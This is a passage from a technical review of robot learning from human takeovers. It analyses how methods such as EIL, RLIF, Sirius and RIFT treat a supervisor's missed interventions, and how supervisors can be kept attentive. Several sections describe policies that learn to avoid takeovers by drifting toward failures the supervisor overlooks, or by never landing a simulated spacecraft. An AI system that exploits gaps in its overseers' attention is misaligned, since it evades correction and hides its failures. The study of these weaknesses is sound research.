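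The drag does more harm when it conflicts with a correction. Suppose the supervisor caught the same kind of drag on another day and lifted the box 4 centimetres. If the log holds nine missed steps for every corrective one, the missed steps and the corrective steps have equal total weight. The squared error is then smallest when the robot lifts the box 2 centimetres, which may still crack the glass.

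The weighting helps when the supervisor is attentive. On a simulated threading task with one operator, IWR reached 87% success, compared with 75% both for HG-DAgger and for mixing in the robot's steps without weighting. On a simulated coffee-making task with three operators, IWR reached 88% and HG-DAgger 70%.

Liu and colleagues refine this scheme in their system, Sirius. They sort the log into four classes and give each step the weight

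*w* = *P*\*(class) / *P*(class),

where *P* is the share of the log that the class makes up and *P*\* is the share of training that the engineers want it to have. They set *P*\* to one half for interventions and to zero for the steps just before them. Demonstrations keep their original share, and ordinary robot steps get the remainder. The table applies the rule to the example.

| Class | Share of the log | Share of training | Weight per step |
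|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Steps just before an intervention | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot steps, including the drag | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |

The zero weight is meant to keep the robot from copying its mistakes, but it applies only if someone intervenes. If the supervisor had taken over at the end of the drag, its last 15 steps would have had no weight. Because she did not, all 20 steps have a weight of 0.53 and again make up about 0.1% of training. The 30 corrective steps she did not supply would have made up about 1.5%. By this measure, the training weight lost in missing corrections is roughly 14 times the weight added by the robot's mistakes.

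Liu and colleagues chose 15 steps because their operator took about two seconds to react. If a supervisor takes four seconds, another 15 or so failing steps fall outside the window and count as ordinary robot work. When examples conflict, their policy produces a mixture of possible actions instead of a single one. After nine missed steps for every corrective one, it would therefore lift the box about half of the time and drag it otherwise, rather than lift it halfway.

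Sirius may remove some missed failures by accident. When its memory is full, it first discards the runs with the fewest interventions. Liu and colleagues adopted this rule to save space and speed up training, and in simulation a memory limited to 500 runs worked as well as keeping everything, or better. The rule also removes runs with no interventions, some of which presumably contain failures that nobody noticed. A run with a missed failure would stay in memory if the supervisor had taken over several times elsewhere in it.

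### Silence as "good enough"

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), turns the assumption that silence means "good enough" into a training rule. The full version of the method sorts each pair of a situation *s* and an action *a* into three categories, which can overlap:

- Good enough: whatever the robot did until shortly before a takeover.
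- Bad: what the robot did just before the takeover, and optionally the first part of the person's recovery.
- Intervention: everything the person did while in control.

The learner then fits a score function *Q*(*s*, *a*). The score works as a cost, so the policy picks the action with the lowest score. Each category places a constraint on it:

- Good enough: *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B*
- Bad: *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *B*
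- Intervention: *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *Q*(*s*, *a*′) for every other action *a*′

*B* is a fixed threshold, which Spencer and colleagues set to 0. The zero-one objective counts how many constraints a score function breaks, and training looks for the function that breaks the fewest:

(good-enough pairs with *Q* > *B*) + (bad pairs with *Q* ≤ *B*) + *λ* × (cases where another action scores as low as the person's, or lower)

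The constant *λ* sets how much copying the person matters.

The drag drew no takeover, so all 20 of its steps are in the good-enough category. Suppose the score function correctly gives the drag a cost of 3. The first term adds a penalty of 20, one point for each step. If the cost falls to 0 or below, the penalty disappears. This term therefore rewards the learner for treating the failure as acceptable. In practice, Spencer and colleagues replace the count with a smoother penalty, max(0, *Q* − *B*), which is larger the worse the learner rates the drag.

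Suppose the robot drags boxes across glasses ten times and the supervisor takes over in four of them. The zero-one count is lowest if the method treats the drag as good enough, because six of the ten drags passed without a takeover. The smoother penalty is lowest when the drag's score is exactly at the threshold. In both versions, the four takeovers are not enough to rule out the drag.

The robot may still prefer lifting the box to dragging it, since a good-enough action is not necessarily the one that scores best, but the method no longer pushes it to avoid dragging. The method relies on an expert who takes over as soon as the robot leaves the good-enough region, and Spencer and colleagues told their human expert to intervene as consistently as possible. They also tested a simulated expert who intervened inconsistently and found that the inconsistency limited what the robot could learn.

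### Penalising takeovers

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. Someone normally has to define the reward, which is hard for a task like unfolding a cloth. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) derives the reward from takeovers instead. The step just before a takeover gets −1 and every other step gets 0. Earlier actions are also penalized, because an action's value depends on the rewards that follow it. With a typical discount of 0.99 per step, an action 15 steps before the penalized one receives about −0.86.

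Every step of the missed drag scores 0, the same as a perfect placement. For their mathematical analysis, Luo and colleagues add 1 to every score, which gives the drag 20 points but does not change the result.

RLIF assumes less about the supervisor than EIL does, requiring only that she be more likely to take over when the robot is doing badly. If she catches four drags out of ten, the average penalty for a drag is 0.4, which is still worse than the penalty for a clean placement, which she hardly ever interrupts. But if the policy has to choose between two failures, and she catches nine out of ten fumbled grasps but only four out of ten drags, dragging gets the smaller penalty. Training to avoid takeovers can therefore steer a robot towards the failures its supervisor tends to overlook.

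Luo and colleagues simulate an imperfect expert, who takes over with a probability of about 95% at each step where her own action would be clearly better, and 5% elsewhere. But the model draws each step independently, so the chance of missing all 20 steps of the drag would be 0.05²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶. A person who looks at her phone for three seconds misses all 20 at once. The simulated expert therefore makes errors at single steps but almost never misses a whole failure. It also reacts to single poor actions, whereas lack of progress predicted real takeovers better in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues.

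Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a real operator. A robot arm learned to insert a peg with 100% success in about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success. These were short sessions with an expert user, conditions in which misses are least likely.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show that among behaviours that never trigger a takeover, RLIF amounts to training with no reward. In one of their simulations, the supervisor stops a spacecraft only if it descends too fast near the ground, and RLIF learned to avoid takeovers by never landing. They add that methods like this assume that takeovers are informative enough to define the task, an assumption "neither stated nor satisfied in many practical settings". Missed interventions make takeovers even less informative. Pronovost and colleagues' own method also favours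 actions that an earlier policy would have chosen. This stops the spacecraft from hovering, but it would do little to prevent the dragging if the earlier policy was the one that dragged the box.

Q-OIL, the method of Teegavarapu and colleagues, adds a bonus to the steps in which the person was in control, and otherwise relies on a separate reward for completing the task. It estimates future reward from the task reward alone, because the bonus would otherwise spread backwards and reward the mistakes that led to the takeover. Because the person did not intervene, the drag earns neither a bonus nor a penalty. The task reward could still reflect the failure, but not if the robot receives it simply for closing the carton.

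### Modelling the supervisor's decision

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, estimate how likely the supervisor was to intervene at each moment, and train the policy to agree with what she did. They write that choosing not to intervene "means the robot's actions were already good enough in those intervals". In simplified form, their model is

chance of a takeover = Φ(value of her action − value of what she expects the robot to do − *c*),

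where *c* is the effort of taking over. The function Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(3) is 99.9%. The values come from the policy itself. If one action is worth 4 more than another, the policy is about 55 times as likely to choose it.

Suppose the policy assigns lifting the box a value 4 points higher than dragging it, the supervisor expects a drag, and *c* is 1. The chance of a takeover is then Φ(3), or 99.9%, at every step, but the log contains 20 steps without one. The model has no term for inattention, so training has to raise the probability of those steps in some other way.

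When a supervisor fails to stop a robot from dragging a box it should have lifted, the learning method can raise the value of dragging, so the robot learns that dragging was fine. If dragging is as good as lifting, the chance that the supervisor stays silent rises from 0.1% to 84% at each step. Training can instead change the model's estimate of what the supervisor expected. If she thought the robot was about to lift the box, she had no reason to step in, and the policy can go on preferring to lift.

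The second explanation is close to complacency, since a supervisor who trusts the robot expects it to do the right thing. But MILE fits the policy and her expectations together, and the log gives no way to tell which of them should change. The model also assumes that her expectations depend only on the robot's current situation, so it cannot represent a supervisor who was paying attention in the morning but not in the afternoon. A lapse term would add a third explanation, that she was not paying attention, which requires no change to the policy or her expectations.

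MILE limits the harm from a missed intervention because it does not copy the robot's actions when the person doesn't take over. The missed intervention affects the policy only through the estimated chance of a takeover. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their model on ten people who supervised a robot arm, and it predicted takeovers better than a neural network or a rule that always predicted no takeover. But people were in control 30–40% of the time and the sessions were short, so there was little opportunity for lapses. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume people have an accurate picture of the robot's policy.

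### Large policies in 2025 and 2026

Engineers now also use takeovers to improve vision-language-action models, which are large policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Only one of five recent systems treats a supervisor's decision to leave the robot alone as approval.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a system that shows the operator what the robot would do next while she is in control. She lets go when she is satisfied, and the method assumes that "release indicates that the operator judges the displayed trajectory acceptable". Training then favours the actions that the robot and the operator carried out over the predictions she rejected. The favoured actions can include some that the robot takes after she lets go. If the robot began an error that she missed just after the release, the steps of that error could enter training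 as preferred behaviour. The same error in the middle of a long stretch without intervention would add nothing to training.

In Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the engineers label every human correction as good, which they call reasonable if "human experts always provide good corrective actions". The robot's own actions get their labels from a learned estimate of how well things are going. *ALOE* (2026) also keeps everything the robot did, including failed fragments, and trains a critic to judge the actions. Neither system treats the lack of an intervention as a label, but a missed failure can still affect training through the run's result. If the engineers count the run as a success because the carton closed, the drag that the supervisor missed becomes part of a successful run.

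Two other systems remove some of the robot's steps or give them less weight in training. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have two operators supervise twelve robots. They warn that "blindly training on unedited rollouts can teach the policy to imitate avoidable failures", so a separate model cuts each run into segments and removes those that are idle or lead to failure. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gives less weight to steps that lead away from the goal, even in successful runs.

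Both filters should work well on stalls and repeated attempts, but the drag is harder to detect because the box moves steadily to where it belongs. Supervisors also tend to react to a lack of progress, so a filter that measures progress may miss the same failures they do. Zhai and colleagues' system has another weakness because it trains a model to predict when a takeover is needed. If it treats periods without a takeover as examples where none was needed, a missed drag would teach the model not to call for help.

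### The methods compared

The table shows what happens to the 20 steps of the drag under each method.

| Method | Use of silence | Effect of the missed drag |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues | discards it | loses a correction, adds no false label |
| Preference learning, Cai and colleagues | discards it | loses a correction and the predicted examples that go with it |
| IWR, Mandlekar and colleagues | copies it, at half of the total weight with the demonstrations | loses a correction, and the policy copies the drag |
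| Sirius, Liu and colleagues | copies it at reduced weight, except just before a takeover | loses a correction, and the policy copies the drag |
| EIL, Spencer and colleagues | labels it good enough | the learner pays a penalty for rating the drag as bad |
| RLIF, Luo and colleagues | scores it 0, the best possible score | the drag scores the same as good work |
| Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues | gives it no bonus or penalty | only the task reward can expose the drag |
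| MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık | fits a model of why she did not intervene | raises the value of the drag or changes what she is assumed to have expected |
| *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* | treats the release of control as approval | the drag may count as preferred behaviour if it follows a release |
| *π*0.6* and *ALOE* | leaves the judgement to a learned estimate of value | the drag may gain approval if the run counts as a success |
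| HELP, Zhai and colleagues | keeps segments that make progress | the drag may pass the filter because the box keeps moving |

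## How much do missed interventions damage the learned policy?

The damage depends more on which failures the supervisor misses than on how many. Even if 98% of the approval labels in a log are correct, the other 2% can teach the robot that one particular mistake is acceptable.

### How many approval labels are wrong?

Suppose that a share *p* of the robot's segments contain a failure, that the supervisor intervenes on a share *h* of those failures, and that she never takes over needlessly. She intervenes on *ph* of all segments and stays silent on the remaining 1 − *ph*. The failures she misses make up *p*(1 − *h*) of all segments. Contamination, the share of approval labels that sit on failures, is therefore

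contamination = *p*(1 − *h*) / (1 − *ph*).

The table applies the formula to 1,000 segments with a failure rate of 5%, which means 50 failures.

| Hit rate | Takeovers | Missed failures | Silent segments | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 5 | 955 | 0.5% |
| 60% | 30 | 20 | 970 | 2.1% |

When the hit rate drops from 90% to 60%, takeovers fall by a third and contamination rises fourfold. An engineer who sees only the log would probably conclude that the robot had improved, although it fails as often as before.

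Contamination as low as 2.1% is no evidence that anyone was watching, because a robot that rarely fails will always produce a log with few wrong approval labels. Contamination can never exceed the failure rate, so it would be only 5% if the supervisor never intervened.

### Why a small percentage misleads

Contamination is an average over the whole log, and most of the log is acceptable work. When a learning method estimates what happens if a box drags across a glass, the relevant examples are other drags. Suppose 20 of the 50 failures are drags, and the supervisor catches 8 of those and all 30 of the other failures. Contamination is only 1.2%, but 60% of the drags are labeled as approved.

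If a failure recurs in much the same form and the supervisor catches a share *h* of its occurrences, the remaining 1 − *h* are labelled good, however rare the failure is. EIL's zero-one objective favours the rating that contradicts fewer of these labels, so the learner accepts the failure once *h* drops below one half, if we leave aside EIL's separate incentive to copy the supervisor's corrections.

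The real threshold is probably higher, because a takeover cuts a failure short. A missed drag adds all 20 of its steps to the training data as good examples. If the supervisor usually takes over after 10 steps, a caught drag adds only 10 bad examples. Drags then produce equal numbers of good and bad examples at a hit rate of two thirds.

In *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, Manwani and Sastry (2011) studied programs that learn to sort examples into two classes when some of the training labels are wrong. They proved that if every label has the same chance of being wrong, and that chance is below 50%, a program that minimises its number of mistakes on those labels ends up as accurate as one trained on correct labels. If the chance is still below 50% but varies between examples, as it does when people overlook some failures more than others, the guarantee holds if the program could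 have sorted every example correctly. Otherwise it can fail. In one of their examples, wrong labels make a dividing line that misplaces four points look better than one that misplaces two.

A robot often cannot perfectly distinguish harmful situations from safe ones. Its camera may not show, for instance, whether a box is heavy enough to crack the glass. Suppose that 60% of the drags in a group that looks uniform to the robot end in damage. With correct labels, the learner would reject the whole group. But if the supervisor catches only 80% of the damaging drags, she takes over in 48% of the group, which is less than half, so the learner accepts all of them. She would have to catch more than 83% of the damaging drags to prevent this.

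The mistake-counting objective tolerates wrong labels best, but it is hard to optimise, so engineers rarely train with it. Manwani and Sastry found that squared error tolerates wrong labels only when all labels are equally likely to be wrong, and that other common objectives do not tolerate them in general. Treating a supervisor's silence as approval produces very unequal errors, because it labels many failures as good work but little good work as failure. The smoother penalty that Spencer and colleagues use to train EIL has no threshold at one half, so even one missed drag against a hundred caught ones pulls the drag's score towards the boundary of good enough, though only weakly.

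If the learning method ignores periods when the supervisor doesn't intervene, missed interventions slow the learning instead. To collect 50 corrections for dragging a box, the robot has to drag one about 56 times if the supervisor catches 90% of drags, and 125 times if she catches 40%.

### Even and uneven misses

RLIF can work even when the supervisor misses most failures, because the average penalty for a kind of failure equals the fraction of those failures she catches. If she misses half of every kind, each penalty halves but their order stays the same, so the robot still learns which behaviour to avoid, though from a weaker signal.

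The mathematical analysis by Luo and colleagues assumes that the supervisor has a better than one-half chance of taking over when the robot's action is clearly poor. This is necessary because their model sets her chance of taking over needlessly at one minus that figure, so at one half she would be as likely to interrupt good work as bad. A real supervisor who seldom takes over needlessly could respond to far fewer than half of the clearly poor actions and still give useful information.

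Missed failures do more harm when the supervisor misses some kinds more often than others. Suppose the packing robot can put a small box into a carton in two ways. Dropping it in crushes a corner 10% of the time, and the damage is hard to overlook. Sliding it in is smooth and quiet but scratches a glass 20% of the time. The robot tries each way 100 times, and the supervisor catches half of the 30 failures.

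| | Failures | Takeovers if she misses half of each kind | Takeovers if she mostly misses scratches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the box | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Sliding the box | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 30 | 15 | 15 |

If the supervisor's misses are evenly spread, sliding leads to more takeovers than dropping, and the robot correctly learns to drop the box. If the supervisor mostly misses scratches, sliding leads to fewer takeovers, so the robot learns to slide. Its failure rate is then 20% instead of 10%, while takeovers fall from 9 to 6 per hundred boxes. The overall hit rate is the same in both cases, so engineers who measured only the hit rate would not notice the problem.

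Attentional lapses affect obvious and subtle failures alike, so they should mostly weaken the penalty. A stricter response criterion and selective checking cause supervisors to miss some kinds of failure more than others, and so would the tendency to react to stalls that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded. When a policy is trained to avoid takeovers, a supervisor who sometimes daydreams may therefore do less damage than one who watches all day but no longer intervenes on small faults.

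Much of the benefit disappears if takeovers are unrelated to how well the robot is doing. Luo and colleagues compared their usual simulated supervisor with one that took over at random. On a scale where a strong controller scores 100, random takeovers lowered RLIF's average score from 78 to 35 on a task of turning a pen in a robot hand, from 104 to 67 for a walking robot, and from 109 to 91 for a hopping one. RLIF also did worse when the supervisor judged the robot's actions less accurately.

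### Falling takeovers over four rounds

The effects build up when engineers retrain repeatedly. In this invented example, the robot works through 2,000 segments per round. Retraining improves it at first and then stops helping, while the supervisor catches a smaller share of its failures each round.

| Round | Failure rate | Hit rate | Failures | Takeovers | Missed failures | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
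| 1 | 20% | 95% | 400 | 380 | 20 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 85% | 200 | 170 | 30 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 5% | 65% | 100 | 65 | 35 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 2.6% |

Missed failures rise from 20 in round 1 to 50 in round 4, even though the robot fails only a quarter as often by then. Half of the failures in round 4 receive approval instead of a correction. Takeovers fall by 23% in that round, although the robot fails as often as in the round before. An engineer who counted every segment without a takeover as a success would estimate the round 4 failure rate at 2.5%, when it is actually 5%.

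The hit rate can fall like this even if the supervisor never tires or grows complacent. Suppose she always catches 95% of obvious failures and 40% of subtle ones. If the first policy makes 320 obvious and 80 subtle failures, she catches 336 of the 400, or 84%. Retraining mostly removes the failures she corrects. If later policies make only 20 obvious failures but still make 80 subtle ones, she catches 51 of 100, because most of the remaining failures are hard to spot.

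Luo and colleagues report that takeovers declined as their simulated hand got better at turning the pen, and they take this as a sign that their model of the supervisor works reasonably. That inference is fair in their simulation, because the supervisor's reliability was fixed, unlike a person's, and they measured the robot's success separately.

Pronovost and colleagues suggest that engineers could keep retraining until the takeover rate drops below a chosen level. With a limit of 3% of segments, the engineers in the example would stop after round 4 and release a robot that fails 5% of the time. In their own experiments, Pronovost and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each policy without a supervisor. In their survey, Gao and colleagues also warn against treating fewer interventions as improvement. They advise counting a run as assisted if a person intervened at any point, even if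 the robot finished it alone.

### Simulated misses

The most direct test of missed takeovers comes from Pronovost and colleagues, who compared RLIF with their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT). RIFT starts from an earlier policy, for example one trained to copy demonstrations, and adjusts it to get the highest value of

−(takeovers) − *ω* × (distance from the earlier policy).

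The distance measures how differently the new policy chooses its actions from the earlier policy, and the constant *ω* sets how much that difference matters. In the main experiments *ω* was very small, 0.001 or 0.01. The first term rules out behaviour that draws takeovers. Among the many remaining behaviours, the second term favours those closest to what the robot already did, whereas RLIF has no preference among them. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the ideal solution draws no more takeovers than the earlier policy. Because the proof concerns takeovers, it gives a weaker guarantee about failures when the supervisor misses some of them.

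The researchers ran the test on their simulated spacecraft, with a simulated supervisor who stopped the run when the craft's action was much worse than the best available one. On every step where she should have stopped it, they suppressed the takeover with a fixed probability. The table gives the share of successful landings afterwards. Its second column gives the calculated chance that such a supervisor would catch a failure that lasts 20 steps, like the drag.

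| Chance of a miss at each step | Chance of catching a 20-step failure | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 99% | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 88% | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 64% | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 18% | 0.20 | 0.95 |

RLIF's results are erratic, with margins of error around 0.2, so only the overall drop from 0.66 to 0.20 is reasonably clear. RIFT's results hardly got worse. Pronovost and colleagues explain that a miss has the same average effect as a smaller penalty, as with the evenly spread misses above.

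Needless takeovers did RIFT more harm. When they interrupted about 90% of otherwise good runs, RIFT's success rate fell to 0.91. At 99%, it fell to 0.61, about the same as RLIF's. In this simulation a takeover ends the run, so the robot never experiences what would have happened next. A packing supervisor hands control back, so her needless takeovers should do less harm.

The table does not prove that RIFT tolerates an inattentive supervisor, because the simulated supervisor is fairly good even at a miss rate of 0.9 per step. The researchers drew each miss independently, as Luo and colleagues did, so this supervisor still has an 88% chance of reacting at some point during a 20-step failure. A person who spends 90% of the shift looking at her phone, for minutes at a time, also misses 90% of the steps, but she catches only about 10% of the failures.

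The 0.99 setting is a harsher test because it leaves a hit rate of 18% on such a failure, and RIFT's 0.95 there is impressive. But misses were still equally likely for every kind of failure, so nothing steered the craft towards the subtle ones. Training also ran for 2.5 million steps, and a faint signal is easier to learn from when there is that much data. A packing robot that records seven or eight steps a second would need about 90 hours of work to produce as many.

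RIFT also depends on the quality of the earlier policy. In one experiment, Pronovost and colleagues started it from a policy that was trained only to avoid takeovers and landed successfully nearly half the time. RIFT made no meaningful difference. In a warehouse, the earlier policy is usually the previous day's, which may already drag boxes. No human supervisors took part in these experiments.

### Late takeovers

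Pronovost and colleagues also delayed every takeover by a fixed number of steps. RLIF's success was 0.62 without delay, between 0.27 and 0.46 with delays of 4 to 20 steps, and 0.01 with a delay of 32. RIFT stayed at about 0.99 with a delay of 64 steps. The simulated supervisor never missed a takeover in this test, because if a run ended during the delay, the takeover was applied on the last step. RLIF failed because the penalty was applied to an action taken long after the mistake.

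*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* uses data from human supervisors who watched simulated cars and took over when the cars drove badly. The researchers asked the supervisors to be more tolerant as the cars improved, to imitate growing trust. Several times, supervisors also delayed without being prompted, either by not reacting in time or by waiting to see whether the car would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. The researchers then trained policies on these data with HG-DAgger, which discards the periods when the supervisor did not intervene, and with EIL, which treats the car's driving in those periods as good enough. The table shows the share of test drives that ended early, because the car collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

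| Simulated road | HG-DAgger | EIL |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% |
| Left turn at an intersection | 45% | 44% |

On the highway, EIL's car was the fastest and always crashed or left the road, after covering about a quarter of the distance HG-DAgger's car did. The researchers think EIL learned an overly optimistic view of the road from stretches where the supervisor should already have stepped in. The supervisors had intervened more than 2,200 times, so the failures weren't caused by a shortage of takeovers. On the other two roads, EIL did as well as HG-DAgger or slightly better. Learning from a supervisor's inaction can therefore be worse than ignoring it, but delayed takeovers don't always have this effect.

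HG-DAgger also does worse when the expert takes over late. The same researchers trained it to control a simulated humanoid robot, using equal amounts of data from a simulated expert who took over early, moderately late or very late. Their measure of runs that ended early was 2.1 with early takeovers, 4.3 with moderately late ones and 6.7 with very late ones. They write that if the expert steps in only when a robot is about to hit a tree, the robot may learn how to avoid trees without learning to stay on its path.

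Taking over too early can also weaken the learned policy. In *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated expert took over at one of six fixed moments in a drawer-opening task, with the object to be grasped in an unfamiliar position. After training on the same number of expert actions in each case, the robot succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over at once and 78% when it had taken over at step 80. An expert who takes over early uses much of the effort on steps the robot can already do, but one who arrives after the difficult moment misses what the robot needed to learn.

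Zhao and colleagues also imitated a human supervisor with a rule that took over after a failure had occurred. In 12 of 15 simulated comparisons, the robot learned less from the resulting data than from the same number of expert actions in complete demonstrations. On a real cable-insertion task, it learned more from the takeover data, though the late takeovers forced the operator to realign the connector and try again. The usual advantage of learning from interventions seems to depend on good timing, which a tired or trusting supervisor loses.

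### Inconsistent supervisors

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues presented EIL at a robotics conference in 2020, and reviewers raised the problem of wrong labels in their published reviews. One asked what would happen if a badly chosen window before each takeover mislabelled part of the data, and whether the method could adapt to how readily a given expert intervenes. Another doubted that people would take over as soon as the robot left the good-enough region, because they cannot pay attention constantly.

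In the longer journal version, Spencer and colleagues write that EIL's performance degrades gradually to that of HG-DAgger when the windows are badly chosen. But each window is measured back from a takeover, so it offers no protection if the supervisor never takes over.

Another experiment varied how large a fault had to be before a simulated expert intervened. An expert who intervened at the slightest fault had to supply many actions, because the robot never got to make mistakes and learn from them. An expert who tolerated almost any fault gave too little feedback for the robot to learn. An intermediate threshold worked best. However, the simulated expert always applied its threshold consistently.

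Spencer and colleagues' experiment with an inconsistent expert is closer to learning from a real supervisor. The robot learned to steer in a car-racing game from small, simplified images. The expert was a neural network that both drove and scored the driving. It often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so EIL labelled some bad situations as good and some good ones as bad. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but then both stopped improving. The final policy also depended heavily on the random starting values used in training. The researchers regard this as a good indication of how a novice supervisor might affect learning.

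False approval labels cannot be the whole cause of the ceiling, because HG-DAgger also reached one and doesn't use silence. The expert's inconsistency also affected when takeovers happened, which matters to both methods. Spencer and colleagues did not report how many labels were wrong, so we cannot tell from their experiment how many wrong labels a policy can tolerate.

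## How can supervisors be kept attentive or relieved of constant watching?

Nobody knows how many missed interventions a policy can tolerate, so it makes sense to prevent as many as possible. An employer can change the supervisor's job so that she keeps noticing failures, or install software that alerts her when the robot needs help, so she doesn't have to watch in between. Most of the evidence on changing the job comes from outside robotics, especially from studies of airport security officers who search X-ray images of luggage. Robotics researchers have worked almost entirely on the software.

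### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth's clock-watchers recovered fully after half an hour's rest. At European airports, security officers may examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, and must then take a ten-minute break or do another job. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had officers search simulated luggage for an hour. One group rested for ten minutes after every 20, and the other worked without a break. Neither group's performance declined, but the officers who took breaks felt less distress.

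In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) studied officers at a working airport for four months. One group of 22 could work for up to an hour at a time and stop sooner if they felt tired, while another 19 kept to about 20 minutes. The two groups found 85.5% and 85.7% of the test images. Sessions with the longer limit lasted only 35 minutes on average, so the result is better evidence for half-hour sessions than for hour-long ones. There was no sign of harm building up over the four months.

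In the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when images arrived quickly. Buser and colleagues also describe an earlier airport study, by Meuter and Lacherez, of officers who examined more than 5.4 images a minute. The officers' hit rate was 94% at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

Differences between officers accounted for 5.5 times as much of the explained variation in hit rate as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. An employer might therefore gain more by choosing supervisors who are good at noticing failures than by tightening the break schedule.

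Robot supervisors may need breaks more than these officers. An officer has up to 20 seconds to decide about each bag, and the image stays on the screen, whereas a slipping grasp is visible only briefly. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* likewise suggests that radiologists mostly improved over a session partly because the signs of a tumour stay visible. Half an hour seems a sensible limit on supervising a robot without a break, although nobody has tested it. Other jobs offer little guidance, since the review *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* found the literature on how long people should work without a break contradictory.

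The airport study cannot show whether rotation works as well as rest, because officers in both groups either changed jobs or took a break after each session. A packing supervisor could alternate between watching the robot and packing boxes by hand. This might also preserve her packing skill, which matters if skilled people catch more faults, as they did in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. She should not watch and pack at the same time, because competing work made people complacent in the 1993 flight simulation.

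### Workload, prompts and rewards

At 5.4 images a minute, an officer has 11 seconds for each image and usually needs less than four. A packing robot whose segments last three seconds produces 20 of them a minute. A segment is much simpler than a suitcase, so the comparison is loose, but a supervisor of even one robot has little spare time, and each extra robot leaves less. Hemmerich and colleagues note that too little work can also hurt performance, so fewer robots isn't always better. An employer would have to find the right number by measuring hit rates.

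Officers also must make a decision on every bag, whereas a robot's supervisor acts only when she notices trouble. The robot could pause before closing each carton and wait for her to accept or reject the contents. She would then judge a still picture at her own pace, when a cracked glass would be as easy to see as at any other time. But she might learn to accept cartons without looking, just as drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

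Spoken prompts have had some success with drivers. In *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* (Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues, 2024), 39 people drove a simulated car that controlled its own speed. Roadside signs sometimes required them to take over. When a voice in the car also read the signs aloud, people were slightly better at telling critical messages from the others, with their sensitivity score rising from 3.54 to 3.80. They also responded 158 metres before the sign instead of 67. Much of the extra distance came from the voice starting 250 metres away, before anyone could read the sign.

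Pi-Ruano and colleagues also tested whether the voice kept drivers alert to something it didn't mention, the brake lights of the car ahead. Drivers who had the voice only in the first half of the experiment reacted in 1.8 seconds in both halves. Drivers who had it only in the second half took about 2.1 seconds throughout. The researchers take this to mean that the first group stayed alert after the voice stopped. However, the second group did not react faster once they had the voice, and the groups already differed in their tendency to mind-wander. The drives lasted about 90 minutes in total, which is too short to show whether any benefit would last for a shift.

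Monetary incentives can remove the decline in attention during short tasks. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* found that the most reliable method was to make people who had already done one ten-minute watch expect a large loss. An employer probably couldn't keep up that threat for eight hours, and a supervisor who feared a large loss might take over whenever the robot wobbled.

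### Planted failures

Airports also test their officers while they work. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes US Federal Aviation Administration plans for scanning machines to insert pictures of guns and other weapons into luggage images at random and record how officers respond. The technique is called threat image projection. The machine tells the officer when an image was a test, and staff screen the bag again in case it also contains a real weapon. In the four-month airport study, officers saw about one planted image in every 45 bags.

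Planted images make targets more common, and people catch a larger share of targets when they are more common. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people searching for rare targets looked at fewer objects in each image and decided sooner that no target was there. In the packing example, retraining cut the failures in a shift of 1,000 segments from 20 to 5. Planting 15 more would bring the number shown to the supervisor back to 20 without making the robot worse.

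It is less clear how much planted images improve the detection of real weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) write that planted images increase officers' attention and motivation, but that officers must not be able to recognise them by visual flaws. The airport study does not show how well officers would do without planted images, because both groups saw them.

Planted failures also let engineers measure the hit rate, which they cannot get from the log, because they know how many failures they planted. If the supervisor catches 30 out of 50, her measured hit rate is 60%. The usual 95% interval is

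0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.14,

so her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. At 15 planted failures a shift, even this rough figure takes more than three shifts to collect. Comparing the start of her shifts with the end is harder still. With 50 planted failures in each period, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points, so a drop from 60% to 45% could easily look like chance. Engineers could pool several supervisors to get a clearer figure, but they would then lose sight of the differences between individuals.

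The measured hit rate also applies only to the kinds of failure that engineers plant. A supervisor who catches nine out of ten planted bottle drops may still miss most scratched glasses.

### Planting a failure on a physical robot

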